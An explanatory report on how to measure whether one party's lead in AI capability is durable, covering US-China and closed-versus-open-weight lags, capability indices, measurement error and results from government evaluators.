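# How to judge whether a lead in AI capability is durable

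## What is a capability lead, and what would make it durable?

A capability lead is the advantage that one AI developer or country has over another in what its best AI models can do. People mostly state it in months. A six-month lead means that the follower's best models can do today what the leader's could do six months ago. Governments and companies plan around such figures. A government that thinks its companies are well ahead may feel free to regulate them, and a company that thinks it is well ahead may delay a model's release to test it more. Both plans can fail if the lead disappears sooner than expected, so governments and companies also need to know how long it is likely to last.

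Most of the recent argument concerns the United States and China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, claims that tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on the copying of American models could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Zilan Qian, who studies AI regulation at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded that the policies on offer imply that a larger lead is always better.

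The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, so it can be lower than the true frontier when a model is released late or never. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The leader is the party with the most capable model, and the follower is the party compared with it. Either can be a company, a country or a class of models.

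### A common scale

Comparing leader and follower takes a scale that covers both. Single benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models, serve badly over long periods, because once the best models all score near 100% the test can no longer separate them. The scale that recurs in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computes from several dozen benchmarks. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in an earlier form, resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Wherever several models have taken the same tests, the overlap reveals which tests are harder, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones. In the version that Epoch AI now uses, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

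$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To give a feel for the points: on a sharply separating benchmark (*α* = 0.21, Epoch's figure for the puzzle test ARC-AGI) pitched midway between two models that stand eight points apart, the formula gives the weaker one about 30% and the stronger one about 70%. On a blunter test (*α* = 0.08) the same eight points come to 42% against 58%.

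Epoch AI warns that developers can inflate their models' scores on the index by optimising for particular benchmarks, and that scores shift a little whenever it refits the index to new data. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper objection that, as with IQ, modelling assumptions determine the distances between scores. Ten points low on the scale therefore need not be the same amount of capability as ten points higher up. This is a real problem for a lead stated in points but much less of one for a lead stated in months, because finding the date when the leader was at the follower's level only requires the scale to put models in the right order.

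Graham Webster of Stanford doubts that a single ranking is enough. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he defines a lead as the tasks a skilled user can do with one side's models but not with the other's. By that definition both sides have leads, because some Chinese models that users can run on their own machines without the developer's permission outperform any American model available on those terms. The definition is right about usefulness, but it combines what models can do with the conditions of access to them, and someone deciding whether to slow the frontier wants to know what the models can do. It is still a good reason not to treat a lead on the ECI as a lead in everything.

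The scale can also be used to count frontier generations, if a generation is defined as a rise in frontier capability of a size fixed in advance. Product names are a poor guide because the steps between them vary so much in size. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its comparison of American and Chinese models, GPT-4.1 is almost 12 points above the original GPT-4, while GPT-5.1 is about a quarter of a point above GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a generation of eight points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, would take about seven months. A generation defined in points still has the problem of uneven distances, which a lag measured in months largely avoids.

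### Companies, countries and open models

People use "lead" for three different comparisons, and the answers can differ.

One kind of lead is between companies, where the top place changes hands quickly. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held it between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. That figure understates how long companies stay ahead, because a company's new model can replace its own earlier one at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. Even so, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each held the top place at some point since early 2024.

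The companies that have held the lead are all American, so the lead has not passed between countries. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every frontier model came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. A country can stay ahead even if none of its companies does, because when one falls behind, another can take over. The American lead may therefore be secure even if OpenAI's is fragile.

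The remaining comparison is between closed and open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so anyone can download and run the models, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. The lead that closed models hold affects how soon people can use a new capability without a developer's supervision. According to Epoch AI, from January 2026 open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. This lead is also the easiest to give away, since one leading developer could end it by publishing its best model's parameters.

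Writers often use the gap between open and closed models as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. That worked while nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed, but it may not work for long. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. In the scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 152.7. The difference is far too small to mean much in itself, but the best Chinese model and the best open-weight model may no longer be the same.

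### Four things that "months ahead" can mean

Even once the parties are settled, "how far ahead?" is ambiguous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in frontier AI, Gan (2026) distinguishes four things it could mean. The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on the capability scale. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. The fourth is whether the leader stays ahead until it reaches some milestone, which in Gan's model is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

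A lead can be measured as a gap in points or a lag in time. In a hypothetical case, a leader has 160 points, a follower has 152, and each gains two points a month. The gap is eight points. The leader had 152 points four months ago, so the lag is four months.

Now suppose that only half a point of the follower's monthly gain comes from its own research. The other one and a half points come from diffusion, which is progress the follower gets from the leader's work through publications, departing staff, purchased data, theft or the outputs of the leader's models. (Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and it is the form of diffusion that gets the most attention.) Suppose also that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower gains two points a month at first, then slows as the gap narrows. It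 takes a little over seven months to catch up, almost twice the lag.

If the leader instead slows to a quarter of a point a month, the follower overtakes it after about ten months, when the leader is between 162 and 163. The leader reaches the milestone that matters first if it is at 162, which takes until the eighth month, but the follower gets there first if it is at 165. The initial gap, lag and catch-up time are the same in both cases.

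The eight points and four months in this example are Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models. The figures do not convert into each other by simple division, because at 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months rather than four.

The distinction matters for the claims at the start. When Anthropic writes of a lead of 12 to 24 months, it seems to mean a lag. Amodei's point about slowing down depends on the catch-up time, or on who reaches a milestone first, and those can be longer or shorter than the lag. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. These are illustrative inputs borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not estimates of China's position. In the model, a lead can also weaken without any visible change. If both sides pause while their computing power keeps growing, the capability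 gap stays fixed, but after two years the follower could close it in 5.7 months.

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, there is no obvious milestone until which a lead must last, so anyone who claims that a lead will be enough has to name one, either a date or a capability.

A lag is completed when a follower matches a given model. Until then it is open, and nobody knows how long it will last. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, according to Epoch AI, a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024, so that lag was completed at 14 months. In the same data, which stop in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so that lag was still open at eight months. In Epoch AI's later scores, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores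 148.4 to o3's 147.1, so the lag closed at about nine months.

### Durability

A durable lead is one that will persist through the follower's next releases because its causes will persist, so calling a lead durable is a prediction. Even a lead that looks large when measured can be transient. A long lead in the past is some evidence of durability, and so is a reason to think that whatever produced the lead will continue, but past measurements can't settle the question.

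Lags of the same size can develop quite differently depending on their causes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work. The larger figure is much less certain because nobody can observe that scenario. But if it is roughly right, diffusion has closed about half of the lag China would otherwise have, and a change in how much leaks out of American companies would considerably affect today's lag.

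Anthropic makes a stronger causal claim, that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then into "a durable lead in AI itself". Yet the same paper cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and puts American models only "at least several months ahead". So far, a large advantage in chips has come with only a modest lead in models. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation. It may be right, though it competes with the companies it wants to constrain. One could test its explanation by checking whether the lead grows if governments close those channels.

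Anyone who wants to act on a lead also needs a threshold that the measured lag must pass before the lead counts as durable. One proposal, though not an established norm, is about eighteen months, sustained over several successive frontier generations. This falls in the middle of Anthropic's range, but Anthropic offers that range as a policy goal, not as a test of durability.

Four kinds of evidence help show whether a lead will last. The first is the size of the lag, since one good release can erase a lead of two or three months but rarely one of two years. The second is whether the lag recurs across generations. A single long lag may come from one invention, which the follower needs to copy only once, but luck is a poor explanation for a long lag at each new level of capability. The third is whether the causes of the lead are likely to persist. A lead that rests on scarce chips, for example,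 will end when chips stop being scarce. The fourth is failed attempts to catch up, which count most when the follower had money, talent and a strong motive, because a lead that nobody has seriously challenged may only reflect a lack of interest. Anthropic gives the example of China's chip industry, which has not caught up despite years of heavy state investment, although chips are an input to AI and Chinese AI models have stayed much closer to the lead than Chinese chips have.

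## How is a lead turned into months, and how large is the error?

Evaluators have to infer a lag in months from test scores and release dates. There are several sensible rules for doing this, and their estimates can differ by three months or more, which is a lot when most of the leads in question are shorter than a year.

### Matching the follower to an earlier leader

To compare America and China, Epoch AI lists every model that had its country's highest ECI when it came out. It drops the earliest model from each country, because its data begin in January 2023 and those models were probably not at the true frontier. Then, for each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the best American score was last no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The average over all the days is seven months.

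The time "since the leading American model scored no higher" can be counted from two different dates. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, which scores 139.3, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview (135.3) and o1-mini (136.4) on 12 September 2024, and o1 (142.3) on 17 December. The lag is 4.3 months if counted from the release of o1-mini, the best OpenAI model that R1 matched. It is 1.1 months if counted from the last day o1-mini was still the best American model, just before o1 came out.

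The longest and shortest lags Epoch AI published suggest that it counts from release dates. The longest is GPT-4's 14 months, which ended in May 2024. Claude 3 Opus had already passed GPT-4 by early 2024, so the other reading would give two or three months at most. The shortest is four months, which is consistent with 4.3 months for R1 but not with 1.1. DeepSeek-V3 fits less well. It came out on 26 December 2024 and scores 136.5 in the same table, so it matches o1-mini after only 3.4 months. The scoring may explain this. The table gives V3's December version and its March update a single score, and Epoch AI later put V3 at 133.1, probably too low to match o1-mini.

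Counting from release dates suits the question of durability because a completed lag also starts when the leader releases a model, but it overstates the lag. R1's 4.3 months are counted from the release of o1-mini, which R1 had clearly beaten, since it stood about halfway between o1-mini and o1. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) interpolates between an overestimate, counted from the next model below the follower, and an underestimate, counted from the next model above. This gives 2.7 months for R1.

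Lags measured this way also grow by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, then drop when one is released. By Epoch AI's scores, the lag was 4.3 months when R1 was released and had grown to 8.4 months by 27 May 2025. The next day DeepSeek released an updated R1, and the lag fell to 5.3 months. Claims that China has caught up tend to appear just after a Chinese release, when the lag is shortest, so a daily average is a better guide than any figure from launch week.

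That fall to 5.3 months depended on the one-point tolerance. The updated R1 scored 141.8, half a point below o1, so it matches o1 only with the tolerance. Without it, the best model R1 matches is still o1-mini, and the lag is 8.5 months, about three months longer.

In its comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI replaced the fixed tolerance with a statistical one. It resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index to each sample. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag is four months under this rule, and six months if the open model's score must be strictly higher.

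The 5% rule favors the follower, because a model that loses in 94% of the refits still counts as an equal. This happens more often when the scores are noisier, so poor data shorten the estimated lag when they should only make it less certain. Four months is a defensible figure, but it is closer to the shortest lag that the scores allow than to a best estimate.

### Dividing the gap by the pace

The other common method skips the matching and divides the capability gap by the speed of the frontier:

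$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

If the frontier advances 15 points a year, which is close to its recent pace, the eight-point gap between open and closed models equals 6.4 months. Epoch AI gets six months with strict matching, so the tolerance explains most of the difference between 6.4 months and four. At the same rate, an eighteen-month lag is about 22 points, roughly the gap between o1-mini and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 19 months apart.

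A variant fits a trend line to each side's record-setting models and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers it because it favours neither side and shows whether the gap is growing. However, a straight line smooths over a real breakthrough. The method also relies on a steady pace, which is a problem when progress speeds up.

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 used one set of early benchmark results to produce estimates of China's lag of about five, six and 11 months, depending on the method. The results put K3's estimated ECI at 155.5. Matching K3 to the American models scoring above and below it gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend lines gave 6.1. The same post forecast that, if the Chinese trend continues, it will reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model,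 with a range of about nine to 14 months. Only the 11-month figure estimates how long the best American model of that spring would stay unmatched, but it also depends most on assumptions about the future.

### How far off the scores could be

The scores themselves are uncertain. In the data behind its comparison of America and China, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with a confidence interval from 148.8 to 157.2. At 15 points a year, the interval extends from 2.6 months below the score to 4.1 months above it. In Epoch AI's later data, the score is 153.7 and the interval is wider, from 150.9 to 161.2. That is 2.2 months below the score to 5.9 months above it.

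Combining the leader's interval with the follower's would overstate the error in a lag. In the later data, the upper limit for almost every recent model, American or Chinese, is seven or eight points above its score. This suggests that much of the uncertainty is about where the whole group sits on the scale, and a shift that moves both models equally cancels out when one subtracts their scores. For the eight-point gap between open and closed models, Epoch AI reports a 90% interval of seven to 11 points, or 5.6 to 8.8 months, which is much narrower than the two models' separate intervals would imply.

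Matching gives errors of a similar size. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, according to scaling01. In Epoch AI's scores, the lower end matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the upper end almost equals GPT-5.5, from April 2026. So even if the American models' scores were exact, K3 could have been anywhere from about three to seven months behind on the day it was announced.

An error of three months is three-quarters of a four-month lag but only a sixth of an eighteen-month one. Present methods can distinguish a four-month lag from an eighteen-month one, but not reliably from a seven-month one. A three-month change between two reports is therefore weak evidence that a lead has grown or shrunk, particularly if the reports use different rules for what counts as a match.

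### Why Arena ratings show almost no gap

The AI Index 2026, Stanford's annual survey of the field, calls the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% difference in Arena ratings. Arena is a website where people put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

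A percentage difference between such ratings means very little, because their zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the leader has 1,500 points. A 2.7% lead is then about 40 points, and voters should prefer the leader 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same lead would shrink to 1.6% although the models had not changed. Converting the lead into months also requires knowing how fast the top rating rises. If it rose by 100 points a year, a 40-point lead would equal nearly five months, which is consistent with Epoch AI's results.

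Still, 56% to 44% is close, and voters seem to find the best models of both countries hard to tell apart, probably because many everyday requests are too easy to reveal a difference. For example, the ECI formula predicts that on a sharply separating test (*α* = 0.21) with a difficulty of 130, a model at 150 would score 98.5% and a model at 158 would score 99.7%. If the test's difficulty were midway between the two models, their scores would differ by about 40 percentage points. When both answers are correct, voters can choose based on style or presentation.

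The two kinds of measurement can give very different results, as they did for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scaling01 found K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

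The estimated gap also depends on how an index weights its benchmarks. On the index that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis publishes, scaling01 puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind by matching and 2.9 months behind by trend. Agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand, whereas the ECI's weights come from the data. Someone choosing a product may reasonably prefer Arena or Artificial Analysis, but hard tests are more informative about whether the leader can do things that the follower cannot, and the ECI makes better use of them.

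### What government testers find

Two government institutes run their own tests. In America, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI uses a simpler relative of the ECI formula, in which the chance that a model with capability *θ* solves a task with difficulty *δ* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

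CAISI leaves *α* out of the formula, so every task is treated as separating models equally sharply. It fits the formula to individual tasks, whereas Epoch AI uses scores on whole benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fits trend lines to the best American and Chinese models.

DeepSeek's own results tell a different story. They put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Some of CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from:

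| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning, non-public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

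On the mathematics and science tests, V4 does about as well as Opus 4.6 or better. On the two non-public tests and the cybersecurity test, it is 14 to 17 percentage points behind. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to well-known public benchmarks, or questions from those benchmarks may have leaked into its training data. Alternatively, V4 may be better at mathematics than at long software tasks. CAISI's scores are consistent with both explanations. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is important because it is a US agency comparing a US model with a Chinese one.

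Sampling error matters far less than the choice of tests, which moved the lag from two months to eight. CAISI's overall ratings are 800 ± 28 for V4 and 999 ± 27 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimise harder for public tests, so its estimate of the lag may be too low.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity and compares models directly, without putting them on a common scale. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

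AISI also tested the models on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 combines the short tasks with these simulations, though AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

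The estimates from Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI mostly fall between four and eight months, which is some reassurance, but they are not all independent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* takes its range of four to eight months for the gap between open and closed models from external data, so it shouldn't count as further confirmation.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

Epoch AI says its estimate may also be too low because developers sometimes hold back their best models. Mythos Preview has no official ECI, but scaling01 estimates it at 161 (range 158 to 166) by converting the score that Anthropic published on its own version of the index. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, the best model in Epoch AI's scores was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7. Including Mythos Preview therefore added about three points to the American lead. That is 2.6 months by the trend method, though the effect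 depends on the method. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the amount added by Mythos Preview fell to 1.3 months.

A lag found by matching would be the same whether or not Mythos Preview counts, because Kimi K3 is well below Mythos Preview and matches the same earlier American models either way. This makes the lag robust, but it also means that the lag does not reflect any gain the leader makes above the follower's level, however large. AISI similarly warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

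Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, so the company had the capability earlier than the public date suggests. Chinese developers also finish their models before releasing them, so hidden models bias a matched lag only by the difference between the two delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month.

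### Settings and domains

A model's score also depends on how long testers let it reason, which tools they give it and how many attempts it gets. Evaluators use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites results from the evaluation organisation METR in which elicitation made a larger difference than the model version on some agentic tasks. If testers elicit the leader well and the follower badly, they will overestimate the lag. CAISI guards against this by controlling budgets and software across models, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to check that it was running V4 correctly. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models and says it probably underestimates them slightly.

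Academic papers are a poor source for such comparisons, because anyone who takes "the American frontier" from them risks comparing a new Chinese model with an old American one. Gringras and Salahshoor examined the models tested in thousands of papers and found that the median paper's models were 10.5 ECI points below the best one available at the time, or about eight months of progress at 15 points a year. The difference was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests and used a model with an ECI score, so uncertain dates may account for part of the larger figure.

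A single number hides real differences between domains. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work, and none tests cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 did much worse when AISI and CAISI tested it on cyberattacks. CAISI cautions that its preliminary rating of K3's cyber capability has a wider margin of error than its ratings of other models, because it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting software flaws.

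## How long have leads lasted, in AI and in earlier technologies?

How long a lead has lasted depends on whether it ends when a follower matches a particular model or when the follower takes first place. In recent years, China has usually taken less than ten months to match a particular US model, but no country has yet overtaken the United States. The AI record covers less than four years, so older technologies are also worth examining, although few of them closely resemble AI.

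### Companies

GPT-4 had by far the longest run of any single model. By Epoch AI's count, it led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. No model since has reached 100 days, though o1 and o1-mini came close. The next longest runs were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 84 days, GPT-5's 61 and o3-pro's 58.

GPT-4 stayed at the top for a year partly because OpenAI, the company best placed to replace it, had other priorities. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Meanwhile, OpenAI was working on a different kind of model, which became o1.

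The lead has changed less often between companies than between models. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led from the release of o1-mini in September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead three weeks later with o3 and kept it for seven months, through o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Google's second lead lasted 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the lead passed between companies four times, and OpenAI held it for about 90% of the days.

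The margins were often small, though. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only half a point. If a new leader had to be ahead by a full point, GPT-5 would have led for 103 days, longer than o1 did. The ranking also depends on the edition of the index. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its comparison of open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place in February 2026. In a later edition, it scores 1.5 points lower and never led.

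Release dates also hide part of a company's lead. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it. Adding those days to the 352 would overstate the lead, at almost 19 months, because Anthropic also had Claude 3 Opus before the public did.

### The United States and China

Published estimates of the American lead over China in generative AI shrank during 2024. Early that year, when GPT-4 was almost a year old and no Chinese model had matched it, The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers thought China was at least a year behind and might be falling further back. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment company Leonis Capital, put the gap at two to three years. In December, The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions*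 cited experts who thought the leading Chinese models were on a par with their American rivals.

Both judgements went too far, but the lag had shrunk. In Epoch AI's series, it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch gives no date for the minimum of four months, but its scores are consistent with either January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, or 25 July 2025, when Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B that scored higher than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was exactly four months old.

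The first fall in the American lead, from 14 months to about four, took eight months. American developers needed 18 months to get from GPT-4, in March 2023, to o1-mini, in September 2024. Chinese developers made the same progress in eight months, from May 2024 to January 2025, which reduced the gap by ten months.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the world when it came out 15 months after GPT-4, scored only about four points higher. So in May 2024, when China lagged by 14 months, the gap in scores was at most about four points. By the end of 2025 the lag had shrunk to about nine months, but the gap had grown to almost nine points. The longest lag in the series coincided with one of the smallest gaps, so it reflected slow progress at the American frontier in 2023 at least as much as any weakness in China.

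The table gives the completed lags for eight later American models that held the top place. They are based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates, except for Kimi K3's score, which scaling01 estimated at 155.5. A Chinese model counts as matching an American one only if it scored higher.

| American model | Released | First higher-scoring Chinese model | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
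| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 8 |
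| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |

These lags average just under seven months, and none is close to GPT-4's 14 months, or to 18. They haven't shortened steadily, since the two shortest both ended by July 2025 and the longest is o3's. A small difference in score can change a lag by months. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored a quarter of a point below Gemini 3 Pro, and a slightly higher score would have cut that lag from eight months to six. A list of completed lags also leaves out those still running, which may turn out longer. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5.5 Pro.

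China's lag behind the United States fell by more than two-thirds within a year of early 2024, although anyone who called the American lead durable at the start of that period could have pointed to a long lag, agreement among insiders and American restrictions on chip sales. In January 2025, some people thought China had drawn level. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recalls that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek's release. China's lag had just fallen to about four months at that point, and it doubled by the end of May.

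### Since Kimi K3

Kimi K3 set off the same argument again in July 2026. Axios reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He conceded that this gap was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now".

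The excitement over K3 lasted about as long as a typical model stays in first place. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models in the meantime. The six-place fall is weak evidence of how large the lag is, because one developer can fill several places with versions of the same model, but it does show how soon a launch-week ranking goes out of date.

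K3's weaknesses were also clearer on hard tests. The Decoder reported, using Epoch AI's data, that K3 solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved nearly 90%. The next Chinese flagship, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, raised similar doubts. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* accepts the model's benchmark scores as genuine but says it is probably narrower than Anthropic's Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Sol.

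Later estimates put China's lag back near its long-run average. 80,000 Hours says that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported estimates of six to seven months from Epoch AI and three to six months from the software organisation Mozilla, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, written for Tom's Hardware. Six and a half months is close to the average of seven for 2023 to 2025, and the difference is too small to distinguish from measurement error.

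The lead over Chinese models may be about to grow. Ahmed also reported an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites people familiar with the matter who say Z.ai is late with its next flagship, GLM-5.5. They add that Moonshot, which has released a major model every six months, expects to need a year or longer if it loses access to overseas computing power. One of them guessed that Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

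These are anonymous accounts of plans, and a delay at Moonshot would lengthen China's lag only if Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not make up for it. Z.ai has already released GLM-5.4, a smaller model than the one it postponed. A nine-month lag would also have a precedent, since Chinese developers took slightly longer than that to match o3. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind for the past year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up or even winning. The lag could rise to nine months and fall again without making either description more accurate.

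### Open and closed models

The lead of closed models over open-weight ones has been shorter still. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in its first comparison, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, and four months in its second, which covered January to May 2026. The increase is weak evidence that closed models are pulling away, because the second comparison covers only five months, against 34 for the first, and the estimated lag can vary by two months depending on how strictly one defines a match.

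The gaps in points are also hard to compare, because Epoch's scale has changed. The first comparison put the gap at about seven points, roughly the distance between o3 and GPT-5 as Epoch then scored them. In later editions, those two models are only three points apart. The eight-point gap that Epoch found in 2026 is therefore not in the same units as the earlier seven-point gap, so the two figures can't show that the gap has widened.

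Cloutier and colleagues argue that the trend is the opposite. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and choose a separate set of benchmarks for each, because developers soon master any test that becomes popular. They set the era's best result on each benchmark to 100 and average each model's scores across the benchmarks. They measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model.

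Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up with closed ones in each new era. In the early era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Meta's Llama-2-70B, which they call the first open model to approach the frontier, scored only 39.9. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, when Llama-3.1-405B scored 86, almost 17 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

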